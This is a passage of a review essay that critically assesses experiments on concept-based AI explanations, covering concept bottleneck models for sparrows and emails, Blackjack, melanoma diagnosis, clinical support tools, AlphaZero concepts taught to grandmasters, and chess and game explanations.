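In the sparrow experiment, the researchers excluded 38 percent of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 people who failed a check, 130 were working alone, 38 had label-only support, 19 saw fixed concepts and 9 could edit them. The researchers suspect that people working alone overlooked the checks because their screens normally showed little text. If the exclusions left people in the working-alone and label-only groups more careful on average than those in the concept groups, the experiment would understate the benefit of concepts.

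### When the model was wrong

The best result for concepts comes from the emails that the model misclassified. People who saw fixed concepts judged 68 percent of these emails correctly, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the model's answer. Since the model was wrong on a fifth of the emails, this 13-point advantage adds only 2.6 points to overall accuracy, which helps explain why the overall difference was so small.

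People working alone did about as well on these emails as people who saw fixed concepts. The concepts may therefore have helped people resist a misleading answer without helping them understand the emails better.

The evidence for this is limited. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple comparisons) and comes from a pool of only six misclassified emails. People who could edit the concepts saw the same information but did not do significantly better than the label-only group on these emails.

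The advantage also did not recur with sparrows. Judging from the rounded averages, people were right about roughly 55 percent of the misclassified sparrows with the answer alone and 50 percent with fixed concepts. People did better with fixed concepts only on sparrows that the model classified correctly, at 90 percent accuracy compared with 85 percent without them, and this difference was not significant.

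Wrong concepts can help people notice that a model's answer is wrong, but they may also cause people to reject a correct answer. In an exploratory analysis of sparrows the model had classified correctly, people who could not edit the concepts tended to reject the model's answer more often when more of the concepts were wrong. People who could edit them did not show this tendency. The difference between the groups was just significant (p = 0.042), but neither group's own trend could be distinguished from zero.

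### Did editing the concepts help?

Participants were more likely to edit a concept if the model had got it wrong. On sparrows, they changed 33 percent of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5 percent of those it had got right. On emails, they changed 22 and 9 percent. Participants were right about 88 percent of the sparrows for which they edited a concept and 79 percent of the others. On emails, editing made no significant difference to accuracy.

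A difference between the models may explain these results. Correcting a concept can fix a model's answer only if the model answers correctly when given the right concepts. With the labeled concepts, the sparrow model identified all 59 test birds, compared with 81 percent when it used the concepts it predicted itself. The email model improved only from 92 to 93 percent. Correcting every concept could therefore fix the sparrow model's errors, but few of the email model's.

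Bogani and colleagues instead emphasize that sparrow features are easier to see than an "operational tone", and that people are less sure of themselves when they identify sparrows. They recommend bottleneck models for tasks that people find difficult but whose concepts are easy to recognize. This is plausible, but the two tasks differed in several ways, so the experiments can't show which difference mattered.

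About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. When the researchers excluded them from the sparrow results, the editing group's accuracy rose from 83 to 86 percent, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79 percent (p = 0.049). This is the only overall comparison in which a concept group significantly outperformed the label-only group.

However, the exclusion undoes much of the benefit of random assignment. Suppose two thirds of the people in every group are careful. In the label-only group, careful people score 82 percent and the others 73 percent. In the group with editable concepts, they score 86 and 77 percent. Everyone gains 4 points, and the group averages are 79 and 83 percent, as in the experiment. If only careful people edit and the researchers drop the rest from that group, they compare 86 percent with 79 percent, and the gain appears to be 7 points. They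 can't make the same exclusion in the label-only group, because nobody knows which of its members would have edited.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the people who edited may have been more motivated. They argue that this is unlikely to explain the whole result, because excluding people who never edited did not produce a comparable improvement on emails. But their tables show some improvement on emails, where the exclusion raised the editing group's odds of a correct answer from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of people working alone. On sparrows, the increase was from 1.98 to 2.69 times. Motivation may also matter more with sparrows, which require people to look closely at small details.

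The comparison of edited and unedited sparrows has a similar weakness because participants chose when to edit. They may have edited mainly when they could see a feature clearly, and those sparrows may have been easier to identify anyway. Researchers could test editing more directly by requiring a randomly chosen group to check every concept before answering.

Concepts had little effect on confidence or trust. In the email experiment, confidence did not differ between groups. In the sparrow experiment, people who could edit were more confident than people working alone, but not significantly more confident than the label-only group. Average trust in the model did not differ significantly between the groups that had the model's help in either experiment. People who edited agreed less than the label-only group that the system "can perform the task better than a novice human user". Seeing the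 model's mistakes may have caused this, but the statement was one of eight questions, and the comparison again leaves out everyone who could edit but never did.

### Blackjack players and skin specialists

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested bottleneck models with 104 people who played Blackjack. Each person played one game alone and then 14 with a model that suggested moves. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched a standard strategy guide, since even a good move can lose. The concepts included the dealer's first card and the total value of the player's cards.

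The players were in eight groups of 13. Four groups used a model that was 99 percent accurate, and four used one that was 81 percent accurate. For each model, one group saw only the suggested move, one also saw concepts, one could also edit the concepts with sliders, and one had both sliders and saliency maps.

The paper's text and tables disagree in places, so the statistical comparisons are the safest guide. Players who saw concepts chose the correct move more often than players who saw only the suggestion, with p = 0.042 in a one-tailed test, which checks only for improvement. A two-tailed test, which also checks for harm, would give about 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that concepts help.

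Editing did not bring a significant further gain. Of the 52 players who could edit concepts, 23 did. They were not significantly more accurate than the players who could have edited but didn't (p = 0.195), or the players without sliders (p = 0.27). As with the sparrows, the players chose whether to edit, so even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret.

In a second study, Furby and colleagues asked 12 dermatology professionals to distinguish melanoma from seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, in ten photographs. The professionals were right 78 percent of the time, and the model was right 70 percent of the time. All 12 could see and edit the concepts, so the study can't show whether the concepts helped. The seven who edited them and the five who did not were almost equally accurate.

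People's edits helped less than the corrections Koh and colleagues simulated. In both studies, the edits usually made the concepts more accurate, but they improved only the weaker Blackjack model's answers. Just 14 of the specialists' 93 edits and 29 of the players' 243 edits changed the model's answer. Furby and colleagues suggest that people and models rely on different concepts.

Players also seem to have used the sliders to explore how the model would respond, not just to correct it. About two thirds of their edits set a concept to an intermediate value or changed the same concept more than once. Exploring this way may teach them something about the model but can make its current answer worse.

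Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often the specialists agreed with the model. When the specialists did not edit the concepts, they agreed with the model 82 percent of the time, although it was right on only 70 percent of the photographs. The researchers interpret this as too much trust. If the model was equally accurate on the photographs with unedited concepts, the specialists must have given the same wrong answer as the model on at least 12 percent of them. But they might have made those mistakes without the model, and the study had no unaided group for comparison.

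When the specialists did edit concepts, they agreed with the model's original answer only 66 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that editing helped people match their trust to the model's accuracy. But the specialists may also have edited concepts because they already doubted the answer. Blackjack players, by contrast, agreed with the model more often when they edited, but their moves were not significantly better.

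### Dermatologist-style explanations for melanoma

Doctors already use named features to recognize melanoma, so concept explanations should suit them. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) introduces a model that detects features such as gray patterns and white lines. The model diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two features typical of the disease, so the displayed concepts determine its diagnosis.

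In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed pictures of melanomas and moles, first alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. The explanation named the features, outlined them on the picture and included the model's level of certainty. The table gives the results in percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on moles.

| Support | Balanced accuracy | Agreement with the model | Agreement when the model was wrong |
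|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | – | – |
| Diagnosis only | 72.3 | 77.1 | 63.0 |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 73.2 | 79.5 | 67.9 |

The model's diagnosis alone improved clinicians' accuracy by about 6 points. Adding the explanation improved it by less than one more point, which was not significant (p = 0.34). But compared with the diagnosis alone, the explanation raised clinicians' confidence by about 12 percent and their trust by about 18 percent. If the study had measured only confidence and trust, the explanations would have looked clearly successful.

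Clinicians also agreed with the model significantly more often when they saw explanations. Agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose by almost 5 points, but the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9. These results are consistent with no increase in overreliance, but also with a substantial one.

Showing clinicians the model's certainty did not help them decide when to trust it. On a ten-point scale, their average trust was 6.95 when certainty was high and 6.96 when it was low.

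Some of the concepts also had doubtful labels. The dermatologists who labeled the training pictures already knew each diagnosis, which may have influenced the features they marked. The model's most common explanation for a mole was "melanoma simulator", meaning that the mole resembles a melanoma, because one dermatologist had chosen this label for most of the moles. Many participants disagreed with this explanation. When clinicians and the model both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians trusted the model somewhat more if its reasons overlapped with their own, but there was no such relationship for moles.

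A later experiment found a small gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested 76 dermatologists on 16 pictures each, half of them showing melanomas. The dermatologists first saw the pictures with only the model's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they saw the same pictures with the diagnosis and an explanation. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent (p = 0.013), or less than half a picture more diagnosed correctly per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists and fell for 20.

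Accuracy rose by 3.2 points among the dermatologists who worked at their own computers while a webcam tracked their eyes. It rose by 2.3 points among the 25 who instead used a dedicated eye-tracking device, but that gain was not statistically significant. Since the two gains are similar, the smaller group may have had too few people for its gain to reach significance.

Everyone saw the explanations second, so participants could also have improved through practice with the task or the model. The researchers cite evidence that doctors rarely remember individual medical images, but this doesn't rule out practice effects. Showing half of the participants the explanations first would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the explanations.

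The researchers also offer three reasons why this experiment found a gain when the 2024 study did not. The new model was more accurate, participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust, and the explanation included only the feature the model was most certain about. The experiment did not test these reasons separately.

The researchers had also changed how the model reached its diagnosis, to make it more accurate. One output now predicts the diagnosis directly and another predicts the features, so the model is no longer a strict concept bottleneck and can diagnose melanoma without using the features it displays. A displayed feature may still help a dermatologist by drawing attention to something worth checking, even if the model didn't use it. The gain in dermatologists' accuracy therefore isn't evidence that the explanations were faithful to the model.

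The eye-tracking data suggest that dermatologists looked harder when they disagreed with the model, whether or not they saw explanations. With explanations, their eyes stopped at an average of 22.7 points on the screen when they disagreed and 16.7 when they agreed. Without explanations, the averages were 19.6 and 14.2. Part of the increase with explanations may be because there was more on the screen to look at.

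### Other explanations for clinicians

Many studies of explainable AI in medicine don't test concepts. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* reviews 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer. Of these, 17 used image-based explanations, such as heatmaps, and only 8 used text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists. Results for other kinds of explanation can't show whether concept explanations work, but they do show that accuracy, confidence and trust don't always rise and fall together.

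Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a system that predicts risks for kidney patients and pregnant women. It charts how a patient's risk changes over time, ranks the entries in the medical record that most affected the prediction, and adds a summary written by a language model. The ranked entries are inputs to the model, not concepts it has inferred. With the system, 16 clinicians were more confident and reported less mental effort, but their accuracy was about the same as without it.

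In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026), 22 physicians received the same kind of advice, presented as a decision tree, highlighted text, a table or a flowchart. Decision trees required less mental effort, and physicians trusted highlighted text more. The format did not significantly affect the accuracy of their diagnoses. With so few participants, neither study could reliably detect a gain as small as the one in the 2025 melanoma experiment.

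*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) provides more direct evidence of overreliance. In the study, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast ultrasound images with help from a model that was 81 percent accurate. In successive stages, the clinicians saw its diagnosis, the probability of each possible diagnosis, and the suspected location of the tumor. High confidence scores increased trust but also led clinicians to rely on the model too much, which made their diagnoses less accurate. When the scores were low, clinicians trusted and agreed with the model less and took longer to decide.

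## Can people learn new concepts from a model?

In the studies of decisions, people could look at the model's answer while deciding. But a chess player who studies with an engine wants to play better without it. If a strong engine relies on ideas people have never had, a player might be able to learn them.

McGrath and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for concepts that chess players already use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that players might not have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. These concepts have no names, so the researchers couldn't write them as functions of the board. They instead defined a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations that captures knowledge useful for some task.

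### Finding a concept without labels

Training a probe requires labeled examples, which people can't provide for a concept they don't yet know. Schut and colleagues instead compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose from a given position with another line from the same search that AlphaZero rated lower or explored less. If a concept led AlphaZero to choose its line, that concept should be more strongly present along the chosen line than along the other.

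They then looked for the vector v with the smallest total of absolute weights that ranks the chosen line higher at every step:

minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ for every step t

Here z_t⁺ stands for the activations at step t of the chosen line and z_t⁻ for those at the same step of the inferior line. Keeping the total small sets most weights to exactly zero. (A vector of zeros also satisfies these inequalities, so a usable search needs a minimum margin between the two sides.)

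Suppose a layer has three activations and the margin is 1. Subtracting the inferior line's activations from the chosen line's gives (2, 1, 0) after one move and (2, −1, 1) after the next. The best vector is (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a difference of exactly 1 at both steps. It uses only the first activation because adding either of the others would increase the total weight without improving the ranking.

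Many vectors can separate a single pair of lines, so the researchers added inequalities from other worse lines, including some that branch off from the chosen line a few moves later. They reversed the inequalities for plans that succeed by avoiding something, such as losing a piece. They ignored pairs of lines that scored about equally in the search, since AlphaZero's choice between them may have been arbitrary.

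To make unfamiliar ideas more likely, the researchers used positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the network preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one should score on average about 61 percent of the points against the other.

The preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also reports a test of the method on concepts that people already know. When the researchers strengthened the vectors for these concepts in the network's activations, the network did better on puzzles with matching themes. This is evidence that the method can find vectors that affect play, but it doesn't establish that vectors found without labels do so, because there is no list of themed puzzles to test those on.

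### Keeping what is teachable and new

The search finds many useless vectors, such as ones that fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another network could learn from each vector. For each, they collected "prototypes", positions in which AlphaZero's chosen line scores higher along that vector than an inferior line. In one prototype, most players would capture a pawn with a rook to continue their attack on the king, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side of the board.

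The student was an earlier saved version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final network on fewer than 20 percent of the test prototypes. The researchers trained it to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They discarded 97.6 percent of the vectors at this stage. With the concepts they kept, the student learned faster from the prototypes than from the random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

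A teachable concept may still be one that every strong player knows. To estimate novelty, the researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main directions of the activations from each. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k directions of either kind:

novelty = error with k directions from human games − error with k directions from AlphaZero's games

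They kept a vector only if this difference was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining vectors. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass this one.

The score shows that AlphaZero's games describe the vector better than human games do, but it doesn't rule out that a person has had the idea before. The comparison also favored AlphaZero's games because the vectors came from them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may be new only in how it combines familiar ideas or in the positions where it applies.

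They also offer broader evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something human games don't. In the last main block of the network, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, while those from human games spanned 7,857. The raw board positions spanned almost equal numbers (728 and 730), so a greater variety of positions probably doesn't explain the gap. The teaching test matters more, though, because an extra direction is not necessarily a useful chess idea.

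### Four grandmasters and about a hundred puzzles

Each grandmaster worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last phase. They gave the grandmasters no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

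| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, although the fourth solved only one more puzzle. Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

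Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small for these counts. An average of 0.85 across 13 concepts means a total gain of 11 puzzles. With eight gains, three ties and two losses, the changes vary least if five concepts gain two puzzles, three gain one, and two lose one. Their standard deviation is then 1.14, so the standard error is at least 1.14/√13 ≈ 0.32. This puts the average gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the published error. Luck alone is still an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is much weaker than the published error suggests.

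One grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on a concept that combines quiet improving moves with unusual sacrifices. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, two squares further, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. Because of that weakness, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would otherwise lose.

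In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2, partly to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster called the pawn advance "not natural". Both plans break rules that players learn early about the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear exactly what the two positions have in common. They compared the vector with those of known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links fit the examples but don't define the concept.

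Each phase has only four puzzles, so apparent failures to learn are as uncertain as apparent successes. A player who solves two puzzles before studying and one afterward may have learned nothing, or may have faced harder puzzles the second time.

### Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

The study had no control group. A control group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions, then solved the same new puzzles as the other players. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the players learned particular concepts or a more general lesson, such as that AlphaZero's answer is often a quiet move that looks wrong at first.

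Schut and colleagues argue that such a hint would affect top players less than weaker ones, because top players routinely search for hidden ideas. That may be true, but these players had missed three quarters of the first puzzles, so a hint about what kind of move to look for could still have helped them.

The experiment with the student network did compare prototypes with random positions, and its result supports both explanations. The network learned a concept faster from that concept's prototypes than from random positions. But training on the prototypes also improved its performance on random positions more than training on random positions did. The prototypes therefore seem to be useful for learning how AlphaZero plays in general, and the grandmasters may have benefited from them in the same way.

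The puzzles before and after had to differ, because a player could remember the answer to a repeated one. Random assignment kept the second set from being systematically easier, but with so few puzzles it could easily have been easier by chance. Giving half the players the sets in the opposite order would have helped, though four world-class players are too few to balance the order well.

The study counted a player's move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so its move is usually good, but a different move can be equally good. In the 2023 preprint, one grandmaster disputed a move that counted as correct. A higher score therefore shows that a player agrees more often with AlphaZero, which is close to simulatability. It probably also reflects better chess, but the study did not measure how good the players' other moves were or whether they won more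 games.

Finally, the players learned from lines of play. The vectors determined which puzzles they saw, but nobody told them what the vectors represented. A coach who picked difficult AlphaZero positions by hand might have taught them as much.

The result still shows that the approach can work. After studying 12 to 16 examples, some of the best players in the world agreed with AlphaZero more often on positions they had never seen. They also described some of the ideas as new. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one.

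### Teaching familiar concepts to ordinary players

*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) used control groups, which the grandmaster study lacked, but taught concepts that people had defined in advance. In one experiment, 75 people recruited online played three scored games of Connect 4, in which players drop discs into columns and try to get four in a row. They then interacted with a strong AI player and played three more games without explanations.

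During the middle stage, one group saw no information about the AI player's next move. A second saw the move, and a third saw the move with numbers comparing its value with that of the alternatives. Two other groups saw the move with a reason, for example that it gives control of the center and makes three in a row. The reasons were always correct in one of these groups, while in the other a separate model chose them and was wrong about 14 percent of the time.

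People who saw the model's reasons improved significantly more than people who saw no information, only the move, or the move with values. They improved about as much as people who saw reasons that were always correct. All the groups had the same practice and watched the same kind of player, so these results are better evidence that the explanations themselves helped than the grandmaster study's results are.

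However, Das and colleagues scored each move with the reward function they used to train AI players, rather than measuring the share of games won. In Connect 4, that function rewards the same concepts that the explanations mention. Someone who learns to take the center and make rows of three will score higher, even if they win no more games. The experiment shows that people learned to apply the concepts, but it is weaker evidence that they became better players.

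The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft gently. Plain concept explanations were not enough here, because almost every action moved the craft closer to the center, slowed it down and reduced its tilt, so the same reasons kept appearing. Das and colleagues tried leaving out reasons that weren't urgent and combining repeated steps into one instruction, such as alternating the left and right engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt. Among the 105 participants, the group given both changes improved significantly more than the groups without concept explanations, and also more than the group with plain ones. A correct concept can therefore be useless to a learner if it applies to nearly every move.

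The explanations in both games describe what a move achieves. The model that chose these explanations learned to match moves with written reasons and did not read the AI player's activations. People can evidently learn from such explanations even if the AI player chose its moves in some other way.

### Named ideas or concrete moves?

The grandmasters studied moves without names, while the Connect 4 players saw a name with each move. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) compared these two kinds of information directly, using language models as the players. The models attempted 100 chess puzzles with only the board, with the board and accurate keywords such as "fork", or with the board and engine lines covering several possible replies by the opponent. The score is the estimated chance of winning from the final position, after the opponent has tried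 several replies at each turn.

| Information given | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Concept keywords | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Engine lines | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Best engine play | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Keywords helped the weaker model but not the stronger one, and engine lines helped the weaker model about three times as much as keywords did. A player who knows that a position contains a fork still has to work out which piece should make it and what to do if the opponent avoids it.

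Cui and colleagues also tested written plans with 30 university students, using puzzles from a chess manual. Out of a possible 0.72, the students averaged 0.44 without help, 0.51 with plans that a language model had written from engine lines, and 0.53 with the manual's own explanations. The students could see the plans as they played, so the experiment measured help with the current puzzle, not what they could do later. It also didn't test keywords on people, who may get more from a familiar term than a language model does.

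A concrete plan has the opposite weakness, since it may show exactly what to do in one position but teach nothing about others. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, propose a way to measure whether the idea in an explanation applies to other positions. The explanation must name a motif, a property that is either present or absent on a board, and a language model writes a short program to check for it. The program should return "yes" for positions that follow the engine's preferred move and keep the advantage, and "no" for positions that follow a weaker move.

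Telling these two groups apart is too easy a test. "Black has a pawn on d6" may pass it just because one line happens to leave the pawn there. Press and Golubev therefore add a third group, made up of positions from lines that start like the good one but lose the advantage through a later mistake. These positions look much like the good ones, so a motif that depends on an accidental detail will usually fail on them. The model is given four good and four bad positions, and then the program classifies eight new positions from each of the three groups. Its score is the lowest of the three accuracies. For example, a motif that classifies seven, six and two of the eight positions correctly in the three groups scores 2/8 = 0.25.

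When Press and Golubev asked eight language models directly for motifs, the models' average scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.17. Their method, BinProp, first has a language model propose general motifs. It keeps a motif if the motif occurs more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones and doesn't mostly repeat an earlier one. To explain a particular move, BinProp picks the collected motifs that best fit the positions after that move. All eight models scored higher with BinProp, between 0.17 and 0.30.

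Even a score of 0.30 is low. Flipping a coin for every position would average about 0.35, because the lowest of three accuracies near one half is usually a little below one half. Coin flipping isn't a fair baseline, since real motifs tend to give the same answer on similar boards and an irrelevant one often scores zero. But the comparison still shows that most of these motifs are far from reliable rules. The score is more useful for ranking explanations than for showing that any one of them is reliable.

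Press and Golubev also tested an earlier commentary method, which fits 21 concept probes to Leela's network and gives the five most relevant concepts to a language model, which writes the comment. With the same language model, this commentary scored 0.05, compared with 0.03 for direct prompting and 0.30 for BinProp. The commentary was at a disadvantage because another step had to turn it into programs, and it scored zero if none of them kept its meaning. Still, these results offer little evidence that naming the concepts in a network's activations gives players a rule they can reuse.

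BinProp derives its motifs by comparing winning and losing boards and is not designed to reproduce an engine's reasoning, so a motif could be an excellent lesson even if the engine computes nothing like it. Sets of motifs with higher scores more often matched Stockfish's choice of the better of two continuations, which suggests that the score measures something about good chess.

It is less clear whether the score measures what helps people. Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations and preferred the one with the higher score in 61 percent of 232 choices, with a 95 percent interval from 50 to 72 percent. Two players who judged the same pair made the same choice only 63 percent of the time. The players judged the explanations but did not play afterward. To find out whether people learn anything from a motif, researchers could have one group study positions with the motif and another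 study the same positions without it, then compare their moves on new boards.
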